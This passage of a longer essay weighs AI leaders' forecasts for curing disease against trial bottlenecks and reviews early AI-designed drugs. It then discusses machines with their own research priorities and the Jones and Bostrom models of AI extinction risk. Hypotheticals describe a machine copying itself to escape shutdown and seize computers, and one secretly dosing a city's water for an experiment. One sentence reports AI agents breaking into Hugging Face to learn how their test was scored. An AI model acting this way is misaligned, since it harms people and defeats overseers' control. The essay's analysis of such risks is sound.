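It is harder to recognise that one of those sentences matters. As Ashby argued about equations, producing candidates is easy, but choosing among them takes intelligence. A computer can check a counterexample, but it can't check a concept in the same way, because a concept's value appears only as people use it to explain things. Schmidhuber's curiosity reward offers one possible measure of that value, since a good concept lets a machine describe its data more briefly. Natural selection would score well because it accounts for a vast number of separate facts about plants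 and animals. But the machine would need to have those facts and work out what followed from the idea before it could tell that the idea had shortened its description.

Researchers could test this by training a model only on texts written before some concept existed, much as Artiles and colleagues did with combinations of techniques. For example, they could train a model on texts written no later than 1830, give it the observations of naturalists, and see whether it arrived at natural selection. The model would have to pick out the idea and use it to explain something, such as why the finches on neighbouring islands have different beaks, rather than just produce the phrase among a million others.

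## Disease research as the main case for advanced AI

Heads of AI companies often cite curing disease as a reason to want their most powerful systems. The best-known forecasts come from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both lead companies that benefit when people believe such forecasts.

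### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei tries to work out what would happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubts that it would transform the world within days, because experiments and construction take time. He also doubts that social obstacles or a shortage of data would keep it from achieving much.

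He looks for a position between these extremes by considering the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a result improves when people add only intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. In biology, the scarce inputs are time and good data. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. A measurement of the proteins in a tissue sample may not show which cells they came from. The body's chemistry is also so interconnected that it is hard to isolate the effect of changing one part.

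For these reasons many biologists expect AI only to help analyse existing data. Amodei disagrees because he has in mind a virtual biologist that does the whole job. It would invent new ways of measuring things, choose experiments, and direct robots or people to carry them out, much as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

Amodei then estimates how much such a machine could speed up biology. He thinks biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. He believes the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come years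 earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects are also often small and unfashionable, so money alone does not seem to produce them.

Amodei expects progress at ten times the usual rate, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and researchers have to repeat some experiments before they get them right. But most discoveries don't depend on one another, so machines could work on many at once. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same limits would reduce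 the effect on other sciences.

According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, Amodei imagines preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei allows for some exceptions. Bacteria that evolve resistance in hospitals might be especially hard to control, and if scientists doubled the human lifespan within ten years, they might not know it yet.

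His evidence for the tenfold increase is suggestive but not strong. The same people may make several discoveries because the first one brought them money, equipment and the best students. Nobody in 1990 could have known which of the many odd sequences in bacteria would matter, so CRISPR's delay looks avoidable only in hindsight. If such discoveries depend partly on luck, more attempts would still help, but only as fast as someone can run the experiments.

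The calculation also depends on how fast the rest of biology advances. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace. Overall progress is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth of progress instead of 100. Amodei avoids this result by assuming that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the major discoveries. Much of what follows is testing drugs on people.

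### Hassabis's decade

In April 2025, Hassabis told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce the time to months or even weeks. Ten years is closer to the usual time for developing a drug, including trials, than for designing a molecule, so if AI shortens only the design, most of the ten years will remain.

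He added in the same interview that AI systems could not yet come up with a new hypothesis, so his forecast depended on later systems. Two days after the broadcast, he wrote more cautiously that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease", in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* (2025).

Hassabis has given different timelines for the same goal. In February, Fortune (2026) described a 15-year timeline for his mission of "solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else". By June, the summary of an interview by Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, again gave the period as a decade.

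Amodei's forecast has no fixed date, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought this could happen as early as 2026. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks readers to suppose that 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate appear in about 2027, though he adds that powerful AI could be considerably further away. If it did arrive in 2027, the five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2037, so nothing that has happened so far can refute the forecast.

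In September 2026 Amodei said that AI-powered biology was on an "exponential trend", according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. He was announcing the first result from Anthropic's new biology group, and one result is not enough to establish a trend.

### The trial bottleneck

A simple example shows why many people expect cures to arrive more slowly. Suppose a drug takes 3 years to design and 7 years to test. If AI makes the design s times faster, the total time in years is

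total = 3 / s + 7

If the design were 100 times faster (s = 100), the total would be 7.03 years instead of 10, about 30% less. Making the design a million times faster would save only another eleven days, so a patient who needs the drug today would still wait seven years.

The testing takes so long because companies do it in stages and most drugs fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives these typical figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States:

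| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safety and dose) | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 (early signs of benefit) | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 (benefit and safety at scale) | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. One reply to the bottleneck objection is that AI could choose better drugs to test. If it doubled the success rates in Phases 2 and 3, about a quarter of the drugs would get through. Each drug would still take as long to test, but the same number of trials would produce four times as many medicines. Companies could also test more drugs at once if they could find enough patients, doctors and hospital beds.

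Amodei's own reply is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to distinguish so small a benefit from chance. A common rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of patients in each group and d is the size of the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one with an effect of 0.8 needs only 25. A drug that works very well can therefore have a much smaller trial, and regulators can approve it through a faster track. Amodei thinks that a year from start to finish is feasible, and points out that the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 took nine months. He thinks even that was too slow.

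But a trial also has to detect side effects, and a drug that works very well may still have rare ones. If it seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial that gives it to 25 people will almost certainly miss the harm. About 3,000 people would have to take it for a 95% chance of seeing one case. The vaccine trials were also unusual because the virus was spreading quickly, so researchers did not have to wait long for people to catch it. A drug that prevents dementia at 75 might have to be given to people at 60, so a trial could take 15 years however well the drug worked.

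Amodei recognises this problem in the case of ageing. He hopes that better experiments on cells and animals, or simulations, will predict what a drug does in people, so that trials need fewer rounds. Researchers would still have to check the simulations against real trials before doctors could trust them. The early part of the compressed century might therefore look quite ordinary, with most of the gains coming after researchers had validated the new methods.

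### When more intelligence stops helping

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu have a more general version of the bottleneck objection. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), they divide the economy into physical work and intelligence work, meaning anything people can do remotely. Surgery takes a great deal of thought, but they count it as physical because the surgeon has to be there. They combine the outputs of the two sectors with a formula that economists often use, which in its simplest form is

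Y = [a × P^ρ + (1 − a) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output, P is physical output, I is intelligence output, a is the weight on P, and ρ determines how easily P and I can replace each other. When ρ is negative, P and I are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

With the invented values a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and P = 1, output is 1 when I is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, but it never reaches 2. Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off "intelligence saturation". Doubling the physical output would double the limit to 4. If ρ were 0.5 instead, a hundred times as much intelligence would raise output to about 30, and output would have no limit.

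The result therefore depends on ρ. For their baseline, Kording and Marinescu take ρ from an estimate of how easily manufacturers can replace workers with machines, which makes physical work and intelligence complements. That estimate is a reasonable starting point for a model of wages, but it is little evidence about laboratories. They mention health only as an example, saying that better triage and decision support can improve care but physical throughput and safety ultimately limit it.

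They also cite evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and cheap computers brought only moderate economic growth. This is weak evidence about a machine that can do biology better than any person, because it comes from comparisons among people and from much less capable machines.

Amodei accepts that physical work limits intelligence at first. He disagrees with the model about what happens later, because he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with experiments on cells. Kording and Marinescu also allow for this. If technology gradually turned physical tasks into virtual ones, physical work and intelligence would become easier to substitute for each other, and the gains would continue for longer. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how much of medicine AI can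 move onto computers, and how soon.

### AI-designed drugs at the end of 2026

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that the FDA should decide on in early 2027. In a Phase 2 trial with 259 patients, 67–68% of those on the two highest doses had at least a 75% improvement in their symptoms after 12 weeks, compared with 6% of those on a placebo. Larger trials followed. But there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered", and people dispute whether zasocitinib qualifies. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

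Rentosertib fits the label better, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to find the protein it acts on and to design the molecule. The company tested it in a 12-week Phase 2a trial of 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety.

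Other candidates have failed. AIAIAI.FYI lists one that its developer dropped in Phase 1 and another that failed in Phase 2a. A handful of drugs is too few to tell whether AI improves the success rates in the table, and companies started most of these projects with much weaker AI than they have now.

Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021, designs molecules with an updated version of AlphaFold. The system predicts how a possible medicine would fit its target protein and how tightly it would bind. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, the company reports more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on the most unfamiliar cases, but nobody has independently replicated that result. The Economist counts 17 candidate molecules under development.

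No patient had taken any of them by the middle of 2026. Hassabis had said that trials would begin by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive results from preclinical work, the stage before human trials. It said its first drug programmes were still on their way to the clinic. The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

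A year's delay is common in drug development and is only weak evidence against a ten-year forecast. But five years after its founding, this company had not announced a first patient, despite having excellent AI and plenty of money. That is hard to reconcile with designing drugs in weeks, unless design is now only a small part of the work.

There is some evidence that AI can help with disease research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes asking the company's models to design proteins that stick to 15 chosen targets, an early step towards some medicines. The models worked with little human help, and more than 20% of their designs succeeded. The success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so an average can hide a complete failure on the protein that matters to a particular patient. Even a protein that sticks to its target in a dish may do nothing useful in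 a body.

Isomorphic chose its diseases partly because they suit its AI. Its own programmes focus on cancer and immune disorders. According to The Pharma Letter, these fields have many structurally complex target proteins, where the company's models are strongest. Cancer already accounts for a larger share of research papers than of the disease burden, so an AI's strengths can lead to more work on a disease that is already heavily researched.

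### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the kind of discovery that Amodei's argument depends on. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of genetic sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic says Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

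One AI agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in a virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a family of such systems, which they named ART, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Each system has an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeats about 200 DNA letters long. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd row of repeats.

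The genome of one virus with this system had been public since 2021. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), the biologists who published it had identified the enzyme but described neither the repeats nor the partner gene. Yoon and colleagues explain that people could miss such things because biologists search large databases with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance. Anything odd in another respect goes unnoticed unless an expert looks at the sequence itself, and no expert has time to look at billions of sequences.

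AI models can miss the repeats for much the same reason. Anthropic gave seven of its models the same sequences in two forms. When the DNA was directly in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model noticed them only 32% of the time. In 39% of its attempts with files, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. An AI system that relies on biologists' usual tools may therefore miss the same things they do.

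Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA molecules associated with them more than a year ago. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the group did this by analysing the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found on its own. Mestre had also worked constantly with Anthropic's models for the previous three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude.

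Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He told CNN that information about the research might have reached the model through its training. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied more on existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists had no access to those conversations. Outsiders cannot check the last two claims. Mestre is now moving his work to other AI models.

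Two groups can easily find the same thing independently. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers reported that it had used a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats next to a different family of enzymes. However, Mestre's second explanation has some support even if his data never reached Claude. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that four of the six people behind Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists. They chose the database and the type of enzyme. Claude still made a real but narrower choice when it decided what was interesting within that database.

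The repeats look like an attention-limited problem. Finkelstein says AI can search where students would get too tired or bored, and can follow many unproductive paths quickly. If Mestre's account is right, the problem was less neglected than it seemed, because a group had already spent years on it without publishing. Since the literature leaves out unpublished work, a machine that looks for gaps in it will sometimes find problems that someone has nearly finished.

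Nobody yet knows what ART does. Amodei wrote that Anthropic suspects it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism", but the company has not shown that ART edits anything. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. For CRISPR, that took about 25 years. If ART proves useful, the time from September 2026 to a working tool will be a small test of Amodei's forecast.

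The test will depend partly on laboratory work that people do by hand. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off laboratory tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Anthropic has opened a laboratory where it is studying whether AI can operate equipment with little human help.

### Rare and neglected diseases

Diseases with few researchers seem an obvious use for an AI system with spare capacity. Many of the thousands of rare diseases have no treatment. Companies tend not to work on them because sales would not cover the cost of the research. The same is true of neglected diseases such as Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that affects millions of mostly poor people. Copies of an AI system could study all of these diseases at once.

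In 2024 researchers at Harvard presented TxGNN, an AI program that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, including many that have no treatment. Existing drugs are a sensible place to look because doctors already know a good deal about their side effects. But the program's rankings are only suggestions, and researchers still have to test the drugs on patients.

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis also counts as a rare disease in the United States, so rentosertib is probably among the most promising results so far. Such results do not always last. The company Recursion, for example, used machine learning on images of cells to find a possible drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which abnormal clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. In a trial of 62 patients, scans after a year suggested that the highest dose might be shrinking the clusters, but longer observation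 did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025.

The trial bottleneck is worse for rare diseases. By the rule of thumb above, a trial with 30 patients in each group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 standard deviations or more. If a disease has only 60 known patients, no trial can reliably detect a modest benefit, however many treatments a machine proposes. For the rarest diseases, better predictions of how a drug will affect an individual patient may be more useful than a longer list of drugs.

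Neglected diseases usually have enough patients for a trial, but someone has to pay for it. In 2026 Anthropic announced a drug discovery programme for neglected diseases that pharmaceutical companies would not pursue. R&D World reports that the company presented this partly as a way to gain experience and credibility with the pharmaceutical companies that buy its software. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who helps lead its life sciences work, did not say what would happen to any promising drugs. If no one takes them into trials, the programme will have cut costs only in discovery, the cheapest part of drug development.

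### What the promise assumes

Amodei describes what a machine could do for medicine, but he does not show that it would want to do it. He assumes that the "country of geniuses" in his essay would agree to work on biology because people asked it to. If a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi ran a hospital's cancer trial, it would design drugs only while that served its goal. The medical benefits therefore depend on alignment, or at least on people keeping enough control to make the work serve the machine's goal.

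People already want cures for disease, so a machine that pursued them would share a human goal. But it might spend surprisingly little time designing drugs. Once it had more promising drugs than hospitals could test, another one would save almost nobody. It would do better to study robotics, the statistics of small trials, or why patients decline to take part in trials.

For now, companies decide how much of their AI's time goes to disease, and they have other reasons for doing science. The Economist suggests that their main reason is probably to improve their models. Mathematics suits this purpose well because a computer can check a proof and reward the model at once, while a drug trial may take years. A company that mainly wanted better models would therefore tend to choose theorems over drugs, even if all its staff cared more about cancer. Hassabis told the newspaper that he set out "to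 understand what's going on here in the universe", and it describes practical uses as almost secondary to that goal.

Patients may not care why a machine looked for a cure. A machine that simply accepts the task can cure them as well as one that shares their concern, as long as it keeps accepting the task. How far people should rely on that, and what risks they should take to get cures sooner, depends on what else the machine might do.

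## When different priorities are dangerous, harmless or useful

A machine trying to cure cancer could harm patients, and one interested only in knots might never bother anyone. How much an unusual research agenda matters to people depends on whether people or the machine set it, whether the machine's projects compete with people for resources, and whether people can stop the machine.

### A machine that studies knots

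Suppose a university owns a machine that forecasts the weather. At night, when its computers would otherwise be idle, the machine works on knot theory, the mathematics of tangled loops. It chose the subject itself, and it cares only about knots with exactly 4,001 crossings. The forecasts arrive on time, and a technician can switch the machine off. Hardly any humans share this interest, but it does no harm, and the university may get a theorem from it.

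Then the machine starts using the computers during the day, and the forecasts come late. Its interest now interferes with people's work, but people are used to such conflicts, as when astronomers and doctors want money from the same governments. The university can give the machine less time, though perhaps nobody there can judge whether another thousand hours on these knots would be worthwhile.

The machine becomes dangerous if the technician can no longer switch it off, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers around the world. More computers would help with nearly any project, so it has a reason to keep taking them, along with the land and electricity they need. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, describes the general worry that some goals might require destroying humanity, whether on purpose or by accident. A machine devoted to medieval poetry might take the same computers,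 so the danger does not come from the interest in knots. METR reported in August 2026 that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored, a goal that human students share.

A machine that nobody can stop may still be harmless if its goals require nothing that people need. It might need only a few solar-powered computers in orbit. But people could only hope that these remained enough, because the next theorem it tried to prove might require a thousand times as many. The ability to stop a machine is therefore worth having even when nobody currently wants to use it.

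People could also lose this ability even if the machine never resisted. If it proved useful and gradually took over running the city's hospitals and power stations, the technician could still switch it off, but doing so might kill patients.

### A cure by unacceptable means

Suppose a health ministry orders a machine to find, as fast as it can, a drug that prevents dementia. People have chosen the problem, and the machine fully shares their goal. An ordinary trial might take 15 years. The machine could instead secretly add a candidate drug to one city's water and compare that city with another. With half a million people in each, some of them already close to developing dementia, a difference might appear within a couple of years. But the machine would have experimented on half a million people without asking them.

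Human researchers have done similar things. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama. It did not tell them what disease they had, and it withheld penicillin after the drug had become the standard treatment. The researchers had an ordinary medical interest in syphilis, but the study was wrong because of how they treated the men.

Human control of a machine's research agenda protects people only if the right people have that control. A government could order a machine to study how to identify the government's critics from the way they walk, and an obedient machine would do so. The critics would be safer if the machine preferred to study something harmless, such as knots.

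People who set a machine's agenda can reject a project before it begins. If the machine sets its own, they may learn of the water experiment only once it is under way. Stopping it then, if they still can, would limit the damage but would not undo the exposure of people who had already drunk the water.

### What people lose through neglect

Suppose that a machine could do more medical research than all human scientists together, but it works only on knots. It harms nobody and takes nothing that anyone else needs. People are no worse off than if nobody had built it, but they go without the cures it could have found. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the number of people who die each day of disease, ageing and other tragedies at 170,000, or about 62 million a year. If the machine could prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, it would save about 620,000 lives a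 year by working on medicine instead.

If a machine neglects medicine, the loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved, whereas reporters could interview the victims of an experiment on a city's water. The loss is also easier to repair than the harm from such an experiment. If people can build a second machine that works on medicine, they have lost only time and money. They would be in much more trouble if the first machine stopped them from building others.

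Neglect could even leave people worse off than before if they had come to depend on the machine. If people believed, as Good did, that they would no longer need to invent anything, students might stop training as biologists and universities might close their laboratories. If the machine then stopped working on biology, there would be less medical research than before it was built.

But a machine could be useful to people without sharing all their priorities. If hospitals could test only a thousand new drugs a year, a machine that spent 1% of its time designing the best thousand might save almost as many lives as one that did nothing else. People would lose much more if the machine did no medical work at all. This would not apply to problems that need an enormous amount of thought before producing any useful results, as developing a full theory of ageing might.

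### Wrongs that a society does not see

All these cases use human priorities as the standard, but human priorities may be badly wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that people today are probably taking part in some terrible wrong without knowing it. He means a wrong comparable to slavery, one that does very serious harm to a great many people and for which much of society shares responsibility.

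One of Williams's two arguments is historical. Nearly every past society did things that now seem appalling, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams notes that his parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he doubts it is so special.

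His other argument is about probability. A society can go wrong about abortion, prisons, meat, foreign wars, poverty and much else. Suppose someone is 95% sure that their society is not making a catastrophic mistake on each of 15 such issues. If the issues are independent, the chance that it has avoided catastrophe on all of them is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not that the society is making at least one such mistake. Williams considers these figures conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the mistakes exclude each other. For example, a society may punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, but it can hardly do both to the same criminals.

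The chance of at least one mistake depends on how the issues are related. If all 15 opinions rested on a single moral theory, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the chance could be as low as 5%. The historical argument is also rather informal, as Williams admits that his picture of past wrongdoers is largely an impression. Still, it is hard to think of a society that got everything right, and the burden of proof is on anyone who believes that the present one has.

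Williams addresses his argument to moral realists. Someone who thinks morality is only what a society approves of will not expect a machine to discover that the society is wrong. But they might still find it useful to learn that the society breaks its own rules, for instance because it has misunderstood what some animals can feel.

Williams's argument is a reason to want some machines that do not share all our priorities, though he does not discuss machines himself. If Roman engineers had built a machine with exactly Roman values, it might have helped them run their slave estates more efficiently. A machine with somewhat different concerns might study questions that people prefer to avoid, such as what pigs experience. People who like eating pork have little reason to fund a thorough study of that question. Yet Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year, and Williams points out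 that this could be a catastrophe even if a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a person.

He rejects the idea that people could avoid serious wrongs by doing as little as possible, because they would then fail in any duties to help others and never learn what those duties were. He would rather have faster progress in both ethics and science, which he thinks is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war. If a machine could provide much of that progress, its unusual interests might be among the most useful things about it.

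### Telling a moral discovery from an error

A machine might say that something nearly everyone does is monstrous. People would need some way to tell whether it was right, as the opponents of slavery were, or had made a mistake that no sane person would make.

People could start by separating the parts of the machine's claim. In an example from Williams, people discover that it is always wrong to kill self-aware beings unnecessarily, that dolphins are self-aware, and that certain fishing nets kill them. An engineer also works out how to catch fish without those nets. Biologists can test what dolphins understand and fishermen can try the new nets, so neither group has to rely on the machine, but the moral principle needs a different kind of test.

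People could ask whether the principle follows from beliefs they already hold. Some opponents of slavery appealed to religious beliefs that slave-owners also professed, so slave-owners could have followed the argument without trusting the person who made it. If a machine could not justify the principle in this way, people would have much less reason to agree. But a true principle might conflict with very firmly held beliefs, so this test could reject a real discovery.

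Disgust at a machine's moral conclusion is weak evidence against it, because many slave-owners were outraged by the idea of abolition. Agreement among several machines would be stronger evidence, especially if their developers had trained them in different ways, although machines that had learned from the same books might make the same mistake. A machine's moral conclusion would be suspicious if it required giving that machine more computers.

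When these tests do not settle the matter, it helps to ask what would happen if people acted on the claim and it was false. If people stopped farming pigs for ten years, pig farmers would lose their livelihoods and everyone else would go without pork, but people could then change their minds. If a machine instead persuaded people that only pleasure matters and then converted their brains into something that felt more of it, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Häggström discusses this case, which comes from Bostrom.

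Williams gives a similar reason for keeping laws flexible. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject. The states did not ratify it. He thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have turned out to be wrong. He recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. People could try out a machine's moral advice in the same way. But if a discovery really did demand an irreversible step, people would have to accept or reject it without a trial.

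### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Possible cures and moral progress are reasons to build advanced machines soon, and the possibility that nobody could stop one is a reason to wait. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built two simple models of this choice. (He also worked on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and is not the Benjamin Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge.)

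In the simpler model, AI makes the economy grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, but each year of use carries a probability δ of killing everyone. People have to decide when to stop. Their decision depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the wellbeing it gives, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. Economists usually estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. It is best to keep using the AI until v(c) = g/δ. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them relative to further wealth, so the same risk eventually stops being worth taking.

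How soon this happens depends on a number, γ, that measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is greater than 1, wellbeing can't rise above a certain ceiling, no matter how much consumption grows.

Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and consumption today is 1. People should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10. If γ = 1, v is 6 + log c, so c has to rise to about 55. That takes 40 years, during which there is a one in three chance that everyone dies. If γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so c has to rise only to about 1.57. People should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6 today, people should not use the AI at all.

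Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%, so these results are not forecasts. But even small changes in the assumptions can shift the result from forty years of use to none, and nobody knows the true risk to within one percentage point.

In his other model, people take the whole risk at once, when they first adopt the AI. They should adopt it if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the total wellbeing of everyone alive now and later, with a lower weight on later years. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. This table gives the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite immediately, with and without a halving of the death rate:

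| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much wellbeing wealth can bring. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and the benefit of an extra year of life does not shrink as the benefit of extra wealth does.

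The size of the effect comes mostly from how Jones weights the future. If wellbeing per year of life stays constant, U is proportional to 1 / (0.01 + m), where m is the yearly death rate and 0.01 is an adjustment for impatience and births. Reducing m from 0.01 to 0.005 justifies a risk of 1 − 0.015/0.02 = 25%, even if wealth doesn't increase.

If AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because more of value is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to 91.2%. The adjustment becomes −0.0045 because births outweigh impatience, so the same calculation gives 1 − 0.0005/0.0055, or about 91%. Part of this benefit comes from the population growing faster when fewer people die. But in another of Jones's examples, where the number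 of births each year is fixed, doubling the lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50% if there is no discounting.

The machine's priorities therefore greatly affect how much risk is justified. When γ is 2, an AI that made people rich but neglected medicine would justify a risk of about 5%, whereas one that also doubled their lifespans would justify 29%.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and might accept less risk. He also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. The forum post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* describes another assumption, that society can make a collective decision about AI, as "a big if".

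### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers delay only in terms of the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to surgery for someone with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient, but the disease will do so without it, and the patient may gain many healthy years if it succeeds.

Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 more years to live on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, increases life expectancy if

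(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. The 1,400 years are doing most of the work. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, according to the tables in Bostrom's paper.

If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, it may be better to wait. Let p₀ be the risk now, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

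t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, they should wait a little over nine years. They should wait longer if they care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the two waits become 2.6 and 11.3 years. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress finishes the work quickly and slow progress makes waiting almost useless.

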